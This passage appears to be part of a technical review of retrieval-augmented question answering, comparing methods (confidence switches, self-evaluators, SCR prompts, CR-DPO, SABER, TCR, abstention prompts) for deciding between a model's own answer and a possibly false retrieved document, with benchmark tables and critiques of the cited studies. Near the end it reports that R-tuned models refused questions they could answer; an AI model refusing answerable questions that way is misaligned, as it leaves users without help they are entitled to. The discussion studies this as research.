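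These rates count wrong answers regardless of the probability the model assigned to them, so they don't show whether its confidence scores are reliable. A model that guesses constantly would still work well in a switch if it gave its guesses low scores, and one that seldom guesses could give high scores to every guess it makes. The difference between models might also shrink if the switch's closed-book prompt demands an answer, since that would push cautious models to guess.

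A designer should reset the threshold when the effort setting changes, just as they would for a new model, and look at the scores of the wrong answers in particular. The system also has to recognise refusals. A model may assign a high probability to "I don't know", and a system that scores this like any other answer would keep it and ignore the document.

### Self-evaluators that fail on a new task

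InternalEval depends on the model's assessment of its own answer. Llama-3-8B classified too many of its wrong answers as true, so Huang and colleagues tried to correct this through training. They had the model answer training questions, labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference, and fine-tuned the model to predict the labels.

The table shows percentages before and after this training. An answer counts as recognised if the model called a right answer true or a wrong answer false.

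| Question set | Right answers recognised | Wrong answers recognised | True-context accuracy | False-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88 → 77 | 37 → 76 | 79.0 → 88.7 | 61.7 → 54.7 |
| PopQA | 88 → 57 | 47 → 89 | 69.0 → 92.7 | 40.0 → 28.7 |
| NaturalQA | 85 → 56 | 39 → 89 | 60.3 → 81.7 | 38.7 → 29.7 |
| FreshQA | 71 → 38 | 38 → 97 | 55.7 → 92.0 | 24.0 → 12.7 |
| RedditQA | 85 → 13 | 54 → 100 | 84.7 → 90.3 | 66.5 → 13.1 |
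| ClashEval | 57 → 12 | 51 → 99 | 53.3 → 87.3 | 16.7 → 12.7 |

The training produced a balanced evaluator on TriviaQA, but on RedditQA and ClashEval it reversed the model's bias, and the model called nearly every answer false. InternalEval so followed almost every document. On RedditQA, it scored 90.3% with right documents and 13.1% with wrong ones, close to the 89.8% and 9.7% for plain document prompting.

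Average situated faithfulness across the six sets rose from 54.2% to 57.0%, which hides a drop on RedditQA from 75.6% to 51.7%. ClashEval appeared to improve, from 35.0% to 50.0%, but following every document scores 49.4% there. The trained evaluator had only stopped keeping internal answers, few of which were right on that set.

RedditQA may not have been new to the trained model, because Huang and colleagues list it as a training set in one passage and as an unseen set in another. FreshQA and ClashEval were unseen either way, and the share of right answers that the model recognised fell sharply on both.

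Designers who train an evaluator should test it on at least one task it wasn't trained on, and should report its accuracy on right and wrong answers separately. If it judges far too many answers right, or far too many wrong, setting a new threshold on its probability of "True" may help, since a plain verdict amounts to using a fixed threshold. That works only if the probabilities still rank right answers above wrong ones, and Huang and colleagues didn't report whether they do for the trained evaluator.

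### Absurd documents and plausible ones

InternalConf doesn't examine the document. A model that does can often tell an absurd claim from a plausible one, as these GPT-4o answers from Wu and colleagues show.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer without a page | False claim on the page | Answer with the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did Frank Thompson Jr. become chairman of the House Administration Committee? | 1976 | 1975 | 1965 | 1965 |
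| The same | 1976 | 1975 | 2053 | 1975 |
| Where was Ivan Rybovalov born? | Simferopol | Kharkiv | Sevastopol | Sevastopol |
| The same | Simferopol | Kharkiv | Simpsonsopolis | Simferopol |

In the last row, GPT-4o apparently worked out the real city from its comical distortion.

In line with these examples, Wu and colleagues found that models followed a page less often the further its claim was from the truth, and that more accurate models resisted more strongly. At the same degree of distortion, Claude Opus followed false pages 30% less often than GPT-4o. The measure of distortion is imperfect because some reference answers are wrong. The reference answer for the Olympic 10,000-metre speed skating record is 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h. GPT-4o accepted a page that gave ten times this figure, which is closer to a humanly possible time.

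Using only the model's confidence ignores the document's content, so an unsure model follows even absurd claims, which lowers false-context accuracy. True-context accuracy falls when the model is confidently wrong, because even an excellent source can't change its answer. Letting the model judge the document when it produces the context answer helps with the first problem. But this does little against plausible errors such as the Sevastopol one, and it may cause the model to reject a true statement that contradicts an outdated belief.

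Giving the model more documents can also make it less likely to follow a false one. Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question. When GPT-4o's internal answer was right and the altered page was wrong, the model followed the page 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. For Claude Opus, the rate fell from 28.7% to 23.7%. But Claude Opus also became less likely to follow the page when the page was right and its internal answer was wrong, with the rate falling from 90.1% to 77.8%.

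Chen and colleagues tried a more explicit check on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their prompt tells the model to state the document's answer and its own, compare the two, identify the claim behind any conflict, and judge whether that claim contradicts established knowledge. Accuracy with corrupted documents rose from 63.0% to 78.1%. With a plain instruction to override the document when it conflicts with established facts, accuracy reached 73.5%, so the longer procedure wasn't needed for much of the gain.

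The procedure also lowered accuracy with clean documents from 84.9% to 67.2%. At those rates, it gives more correct answers overall only if more than about 54% of the documents are corrupted. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that needed less computation because it used the procedure only when the conflict scored above 0.7 on a separate prompt. On corrupted documents, this version was just one percentage point more accurate than using the procedure on the same share of questions chosen at random.

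The gains also depended on the type of error. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 88.0% when the document named the wrong person or thing, but only from 68.8% to 71.3% when it contained a shifted date, a gain within the margin of error. This kind of check is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of outdated facts.

### Questions neither source can answer

A rule that chooses between the model's internal answer and the document's answer can't help when both are wrong. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o mini using InternalConf answered an average of 47.5% of questions incorrectly when given wrong documents. Its internal answer was also wrong on 41.0% of questions, so a better rule could have fixed at most the other 6.5 points, where InternalConf discarded a correct internal answer.

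The share of errors caused by the rule differs between datasets. On FreshQA, 61.7% of the final answers were wrong, and the rule caused 14.7 of those percentage points. On ClashEval, where GPT-4o mini answers one question in five without a document, the rule caused almost none of the errors, and no threshold could have noticeably raised accuracy with false documents.

Real search systems have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the tests with Qwen3-8B and five Wikipedia passages described earlier, neither source gave the right answer to 31% of TriviaQA questions.

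The model and the retrieved document may also agree on a wrong answer. For example, an old web page and a model trained on similar pages can both name a company's former chief executive as the current one. A system that looks for conflicts finds none, and the agreement seems to confirm the mistake. Better or more recent documents can fix such cases. Where they aren't available, the system can only limit the damage by declining to answer.

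### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| True-context accuracy declines over months, while the confidence scores stay the same | Facts have changed since training |
| Users report outdated answers, but the calibration set shows no problem | The reference answers are outdated too |
| True-context accuracy drops after a change of model or effort setting | The model guesses more often, or gives its wrong answers higher scores |
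| On a new task, the results are almost the same as with plain document prompting | The self-evaluator rejects nearly every internal answer, or the threshold is too high |
| The system repeats absurd claims on questions where the model is unsure | The rule doesn't examine the document |
| False-context accuracy is low but close to closed-book accuracy | Neither source is right |

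## Methods that avoid a fixed confidence threshold

A switch with a single confidence threshold doesn't examine the document, and it has to return an answer even when the model and the document are both wrong. Some newer methods let the model weigh its own answer against the document, while others estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Most of these methods have no visible threshold, but their prompts and training data still affect how readily the system follows a document.

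### Letting the model decide

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of self-guided confidence reasoning (SCR), their alternative to fixed rules. SCR uses a prompt with a warning that the document may be wrong, and lets the model choose which answer to give.

ImplicitSCR uses a single prompt to have the model judge whether the document is reliable and then give the best answer it can, using both that judgement and its own knowledge. The question comes before the document in the prompt, and the model writes only the final answer.

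ExplicitSCR first collects an internal answer and a context answer from separate prompts, as the fixed rules do. A third prompt contains both answers and the document. The model writes out how it reached its own answer and how confident it is, compares the document with the facts it recalls, and chooses an answer. In one worked example in the prompt, the model's own answer is that Paul Caillaud was a football player, but it can't name a team he played for, so it accepts the document's description of him as a French pharmacist and politician. The Richard Daley case, in which Llama-3-8B recalled the right facts but still answered Philadelphia, also comes from ExplicitSCR.

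The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy in percent with right and wrong documents.

| Question set | InternalConf, right | InternalConf, wrong | ImplicitSCR, right | ImplicitSCR, wrong | ExplicitSCR, right | ExplicitSCR, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 77.0 | 96.3 | 48.0 | 92.3 | 71.3 |
| RedditQA | 82.3 | 79.5 | 91.5 | 79.0 | 92.0 | 73.9 |
| NaturalQA | 84.0 | 49.3 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 51.0 |
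| PopQA | 84.0 | 50.0 | 97.0 | 48.3 | 93.0 | 51.0 |
| FreshQA | 83.6 | 38.3 | 93.7 | 26.3 | 82.7 | 47.0 |
| ClashEval | 64.6 | 20.6 | 89.3 | 25.3 | 82.0 | 17.0 |
| Average | 81.4 | 52.5 | 91.6 | 46.2 | 87.1 | 51.9 |

Average situated faithfulness was 68.9% for ImplicitSCR and 69.5% for ExplicitSCR, compared with 66.9% for InternalConf at its default threshold and 67.8% with a tuned threshold. For GPT-4o, the better SCR version reached 78.1%, compared with 75.6% for tuned InternalConf.

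ImplicitSCR's lead with GPT-4o mini depends on ClashEval. On the other five sets, it averaged 71.2%, slightly below InternalConf's 71.8%, while ExplicitSCR averaged 73.5%.

The stronger argument for ImplicitSCR is that it loses little when documents are right. Its average was 1.7 points below plain document prompting with right documents and 36 points above it with wrong ones. If 5% of documents were wrong, the overall averages would be 89.4% for ImplicitSCR, 89.2% for plain prompting and 82.2% for tuned InternalConf. ImplicitSCR would beat plain prompting unless more than about 95% of the documents were right.

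The ranking was reversed for Llama-3-8B. ImplicitSCR averaged 55.7% and ExplicitSCR 53.5%, compared with 58.7% for InternalConf. The gap was largest with wrong documents. On TriviaQA, accuracy with wrong documents was 64.6% for InternalConf, 34.0% for ExplicitSCR and 23.3% for ImplicitSCR. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker reasoning. Llama-3-8B's confidence was informative when used in a fixed rule, but the model tended to favour the document when given one.

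Asking a model to delete the sentences it judged false and then answer from what remained worked less well. Average situated faithfulness was 46.4% for Llama-3-8B, lower than the 51.0% for plain prompting. For GPT-4o, it was 55.1%, only slightly higher than the 53.9% for plain prompting.

### The balance a prompt sets

Huang and colleagues write that SCR methods "inherently bypass these threshold-tuning challenges". These methods have no numeric threshold to tune, but the prompt still sets how much weight the model gives to the retrieved document relative to its own knowledge, and that balance may not suit the task.

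On TriviaQA, ImplicitSCR behaved like a switch with a high threshold. It scored 6.7 points higher than InternalConf when the documents were right and 29.0 points lower when they were wrong, so it would be the better choice only if more than about 81% of the documents were right. A designer can adjust a switch for a different share of right documents by changing the threshold and recalculating the results from stored answers. Changing a prompt requires running the model again, with no guarantee of how much the trade-off between the two cases will change.

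Whether the question comes before or after the document has a large effect. Huang and colleagues compared the two orders in a preliminary test that gave GPT-4o mini wrong documents.

| Question set | Question first | Document first |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.0% | 33.3% |
| PopQA | 48.3% | 33.1% |
| RedditQA | 78.8% | 46.0% |

The ImplicitSCR prompt puts the question before the document because this order made the model rely more on its own knowledge. The paper doesn't compare the two orders when the document is right, so we don't know how much accuracy this choice loses in that case. On TriviaQA, ImplicitSCR already scored 96.3% with right documents, so putting the document first could add at most 3.7 points, while it loses 14.7 points with wrong documents. The same calculation for all three datasets shows that putting the document first could be better overall only if roughly 80% or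 more of the documents were right. Many real search systems may exceed that share, so the best order, like the best threshold, can depend on document accuracy.

The mix of worked examples in the prompt may also matter. Two of ExplicitSCR's three examples favor the internal answer, and Huang and colleagues didn't report results for a different mix. The wording of the instruction can have a far larger effect. In Jeripity Venkata's tests of 2026 models, the models followed a false sentence nearly always under one set of instructions and about one time in ten under another.

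SCR also needs some tuning on a calibration set. The SCR paper recommends trying both versions on labelled questions from the task and keeping the better one. Picking the better version for each dataset after seeing the test results would have raised GPT-4o mini's average from 69.5%, with ExplicitSCR throughout, to 71.3%. Tuning InternalConf's threshold raised its average by 0.9 points.

### Training a model to compare the sources

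Huang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to compare the two sources better. Their method, CR-DPO, uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred text than the rejected one. In CR-DPO, each text is a written comparison of the two sources.

The model writes both the preferred and the rejected text, using questions on which either its own answer or the document is right, but not both. Suppose the model answers that a robot first took part in surgery in 1995, and a correct document gives 1985. The model gets one prompt stating that the document is right and asking for an explanation, and the resulting argument for 1985 becomes the preferred text. It gets another prompt falsely stating that its own answer is right, and the argument for 1995 becomes the rejected text. When the model's answer is right and the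 document is wrong, the argument for the model's answer becomes the preferred text instead.

The nearly 18,000 training questions came from TriviaQA, NaturalQA, PopQA and RedditQA. The researchers discarded about 2% because the preferred text didn't end with the correct answer. For the best version, they made two pairs per question, using different prompts and examples.

After training, Llama-3-8B's average situated faithfulness rose from 53.5% with ExplicitSCR to 62.4%, above the 60.6% for tuned InternalConf. The trained model also answered "Chicago" to the Daley question. The table reports the same measure and lists FreshQA and ClashEval separately from the other four datasets because the training did not include them.

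| Method, Llama-3-8B | Four training sets | FreshQA and ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain document prompting | 52.5 | 48.2 |
| ExplicitSCR, untrained | 58.4 | 43.9 |
| CR-DPO | 68.8 | 49.8 |
| InternalConf, tuned | 66.5 | 48.8 |
| InternalConf, rescaled | 66.1 | 50.4 |

On the two new sets, CR-DPO was much better than untrained ExplicitSCR but only 1.6 points better than plain prompting. On ClashEval, it scored 86.3% with correct documents and 13.3% with incorrect ones, so it followed nearly every document. On the new sets, it did about as well as a switch with a threshold fitted to them, and it needed no labelled questions from either set. But there was little room for either method to do better than following every document.

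Huang and colleagues also tested which parts of the training mattered. Their starting version used one pair per question and averaged 61.5%. The average fell to 54.1% when the model was trained to answer without written reasoning, to 56.1% when it was trained to imitate only the preferred texts, and to 57.0% when all the questions came from TriviaQA. Replacing the model's own reasoning with GPT-4o's in the TriviaQA-only version lowered the average further, to 55.3%. GPT-4o can defend an answer with facts that Llama-3-8B doesn't know, so the smaller model may learn to invent support for its answers.

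Training also sets how readily the model follows the document rather than its own memory. If the training pairs for each question favour only the source that was right, the share favouring the document depends on how many training questions the model already answers correctly without it. No pair covers a question on which both sources are wrong, so the model isn't trained to reject both.

### Estimating the reliability of both answers

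Zhu and colleagues address the case where both answers are wrong. Their method, SABER, estimates the chance that the internal answer is right and, separately, the chance that the context answer is right. It doesn't change the language model, but it needs access to the model's hidden states. It works in four steps:

1. It records the model's hidden state when the model reads only the question.
2. The model writes three lines of reasoning from its own knowledge and three from the document. The prompts tell it to assume that the source it is using is correct.
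3. The model rereads each line of reasoning with a question about whether it is factually reliable. SABER averages the hidden states for each source.
4. Two small neural networks, one for each answer, use all of this information to estimate the chance that the answer is right.

A threshold, 0.5 by default, then turns the two estimates into a decision.

| Internal answer's estimate | Context answer's estimate | Result |
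|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Below | Internal answer |
| Below | Above | Context answer |
| Above | Above | The answer with the higher estimate |
| Below | Below | "I don't know", or the answer with the higher estimate |

The threshold matters only when the system may decline to answer. If it must always answer, SABER chooses the answer with the higher estimate. This is the optimal rule for choosing between two sources, with SABER's two estimates in place of the true probabilities.

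Its meaning is also clearer than that of InternalConf's threshold, because Chow's rule for refusals applies to it directly. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs w points and declining earns nothing, the system should give an answer whose chance of being right is p when:

p > w / (1 + w)

This gives a threshold of 0.5 if a wrong answer loses 1 point and 0.75 if it loses 3. If the estimates are accurate, the threshold depends on the penalty for mistakes and not on the task. Zhu and colleagues' results with Llama-3.1-8B can be used to check this. The table gives percentages, and its last column is calculated from the two columns before the scores.

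| Threshold | Questions answered | Given answers that were wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.0 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.50 | 65.1 | 16.3 | 43.9 | 22.7 |
| 0.75 | 55.2 | 12.0 | 41.9 | 28.7 |
| 0.85 | 50.2 | 10.0 | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| 0.95 | 41.2 | 7.8 | 34.8 | 28.3 |

With a penalty of 1 per mistake, the predicted threshold of 0.5 scored within 0.1 points of the best threshold found by search. With a penalty of 3, the predicted threshold of 0.75 scored 28.7, while the best threshold, 0.85, scored 30.1. A designer could therefore have set the threshold from the penalty alone and scored nearly as well. However, the test questions came from the same question sets as the training data, which favoured accurate confidence estimates.

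Most of SABER's success came from using the hidden states from the model's reasoning. Versions that used only these hidden states scored 13.4 points higher on average than a version that used only the hidden state from the question, on a score that weights the two kinds of conflict equally. A confidence score calculated before the model receives the document lacks much of the information in these hidden states.

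SABER requires more computation per question than a switch does, because the model generates six lines of reasoning of up to 256 tokens each and then processes all of them again. Its training requires less computation than CR-DPO's. For Llama-3.1-8B, extracting the hidden states took about 5 hours on one GPU and training the two networks took less than 0.2 hours, while CR-DPO took 21 GPU-hours.

### A re-test of the older methods

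Zhu and colleagues compared SABER with ten other methods, including several from Huang and colleagues. They used four open-weight models from 2024 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions where only one source was right. Each figure is the average of two accuracy percentages, one for questions where only the context answer was right and one for questions where only the internal answer was right.

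| Method | ConFiQA | ConflictQA | ConflictBank | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following every document | 58.7 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitSCR | 61.3 | 62.8 | 22.4 | 64.1 | 60.8 |
| ExplicitSCR | 60.5 | 63.1 | 26.3 | 69.8 | 63.0 |
| Raw comparison | 73.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.3 | 65.2 |
| CR-DPO | 68.6 | 88.2 | 68.0 | 92.3 | 76.4 |
| SABER | 82.5 | 91.0 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 69.2 |

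On ConflictBank with Llama-3.1-8B, ImplicitSCR scored 22.4 and SABER 92.5. Poor choices between the document and the model's own answer can't fully explain a score as low as 22.4, because always choosing the same source gives about 50. ImplicitSCR was right on only 39.6% of questions where the document had the right answer and on 5.1% of those where the model did. ExplicitSCR also scored below 30 with this model. On the other three models, ImplicitSCR scored 49 to 53 because it followed nearly every document, right or wrong. The further drop on Llama-3.1-8B was probably due to a problem with the model's replies, such as refusals or answers in an unexpected form.

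It is also not entirely clear which method Zhu and colleagues tested. In one passage they describe ImplicitSCR as sampling several answers and taking the most consistent one, which isn't how Huang and colleagues defined it, but elsewhere they quote the original prompt. Even if the 22.4 is unreliable, the results on the other models show that a warning in the prompt did little to stop small models from following ConflictBank's false documents.

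CR-DPO beat SABER on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but both tests were small. The TriviaQA percentages correspond to 24 questions where only the document was right and 71 where only the model was right. CR-DPO answered 23 of the 24 and 63 of the 71 correctly, while SABER answered 16 and 70. Both got 86 of the 95 right, but CR-DPO scored higher because the average gives the two groups equal weight. On Natural Questions, CR-DPO got 86 of 112 right and SABER got 78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

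Both sets were in CR-DPO's original training mix, and Zhu and colleagues used versions of them that Huang and colleagues prepared. Zhu and colleagues don't say which data they used to train their own copy of CR-DPO, so it is unclear whether any test question appeared in training. If they kept the original mix, ConFiQA and ConflictBank would have been new to CR-DPO, which would help explain why it did worse there.

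SABER had a similar advantage on every set, because its two networks were trained on about 55,000 question-document pairs from all the sets in the table. The researchers kept each question in only one of the training, validation and test portions, so no test question appeared in the training data. But that data included thousands of other questions with documents made in the same way.

### SABER on an unfamiliar question set

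Zhu and colleagues measured this advantage by retraining SABER seven times, leaving out a different question set each time. They treated the three parts of ConFiQA as separate sets. The table compares SABER's results on Llama-3.1-8B with those of raw comparison, which needs no training.

| Question set | SABER trained on all sets | SABER without this set | Raw comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA-QA | 79.6 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
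| ConFiQA-MR | 74.7 | 74.3 | 66.4 |
| ConFiQA-MC | 87.2 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| ConflictQA | 90.5 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| ConflictBank | 88.5 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| TriviaQA | 76.4 | 85.1 | 66.3 |
| Natural Questions | 72.8 | 63.3 | 65.2 |

SABER lost more than 20 points on both ConflictQA and ConflictBank when they were missing from its training data. Its scores were then close to those of raw comparison, and its ConflictBank score was well below ContextEval's 76.0. Its overall accuracy on ConflictBank fell from 79.7% to 54.3%, which is lower than the 69.4% achieved by following every document.

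The smaller losses elsewhere don't show that SABER works on any new task. The three parts of ConFiQA share a method for creating false documents, and so do TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so leaving one out still left similar examples in training. ConflictQA and ConflictBank are better tests of how SABER handles an unfamiliar kind of document.

The scores are also noisy. Zhu and colleagues report 82.6 for TriviaQA in their main comparison but 76.4 here, with the same training set-up. This is another reason not to give much weight to CR-DPO's lead on TriviaQA.

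SABER doesn't require tuning a source-selection threshold, but it does require labelled examples that resemble the documents in use. Its networks have about 5 million parameters to fit, compared with a single value for a threshold. SABER also needs new labels and hidden states whenever the model changes.

### Passing reliability signals to the model

TCR, a method described in *Seeing through the Conflict*, scores how closely the document matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and how able the model is to answer by itself. A small network converts the three scores into vectors, which TCR places before the prompt together with 20 trainable vectors. The model can then take each score into account when it decides how to answer.

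The first two numbers come from two text encoders trained on statements with paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences. One learned to place statements on the same topic close together, even when they contradict each other, and the other learned to separate contradictions from paraphrases. One weakness is that the consistency score compares the document with the question rather than with the model's answer, and many questions contain no factual claim for a document to contradict.

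With a single web page from Google as context, TCR answered 54.8% of Natural Questions correctly with Llama-3-8B and 53.7% with Qwen3-8B. The best competing methods reached 51.2% and 50.3%. TCR increased the number of parameters by 0.3% and kept 94% of the original generation speed.

The TCR paper's results on misleading documents are harder to interpret. The paper reports that TCR reduced how often misleading documents overrode the model's knowledge. Its table marks lower values of this measure as better, but lists 61.9 for TCR and 19.5 for plain prompting with Llama-3-8B. Elsewhere, the paper treats a fall in the same measure as a loss of performance, so the "lower is better" label is probably reversed. The claimed reduction needs checking before anyone relies on it.

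TCR doesn't impose a fixed confidence cut-off, but the trained model behaved much as if it had one. The document changed the model's answer about 42% of the time when the score for confidence in the model's own knowledge was below 0.3, but only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7.

### Declining to answer

Telling a model that it may decline doesn't protect it from a plausible false document. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this with Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models received each question under three conditions: with supportive passages, with passages that lacked the answer, and with one altered passage among four others that lacked the answer. In one altered passage, Anne Archer replaced Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The prompt told the models to decline if the passages didn't contain enough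 information.

When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. With a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason about whether the information was sufficient reduced the answer rate only to 37.8%. The instruction probably explains much of this, because it was about whether the passages contained enough information, which a false passage does, and did not mention that a passage might be wrong.

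Setiawan also compared the passage-based answer with an answer the model gave without passages. The system declined to answer if the two disagreed and the model had stated a confidence of at least 50 out of 100 in its unaided answer. This lowered the rate of answers to misleading questions to 13.3%, but it made the system decline 49.8% of the questions with supportive passages that it would otherwise have answered correctly. The check relies on the model's own knowledge and a fixed confidence cut-off, so it has the same weakness as a switch when the model is confidently wrong.

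Warning the model that the document may be unreliable helps somewhat. Zhu and colleagues changed several prompts to let the model say "I don't know". With plain document prompting, 36.4% of the answers Llama-3.1-8B gave were wrong, compared with 28.8% with ImplicitSCR, which includes such a warning. With SABER, 16.2% were wrong, and it answered slightly more questions than ImplicitSCR, though it had the advantage of training on similar data. Neither study tested a frontier model, so larger models may be better at judging when to decline.

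Models can also refuse too often. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models given only irrelevant documents often refused questions they could have answered unaided. R-tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it can't answer, made this worse. Training with both helpful and unhelpful documents in the prompt reduced it, but better refusals didn't reliably bring better calibration or accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the original Llama-3.1-8B answered 23.5% of ConflictBank questions correctly without documents, but the R-tuned version answered only 2.3% correctly, probably because it refused too often.

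Search results also affect how reliable a confidence score is for deciding whether to decline a question. Zhou and colleagues measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and whether its answer was right, where lower is better. When confidence was measured by agreement among sampled answers to English questions, the Brier score was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 with one helpful passage among ten. A threshold for declining that works when the search finds the answer may therefore be unreliable when it finds nothing useful.
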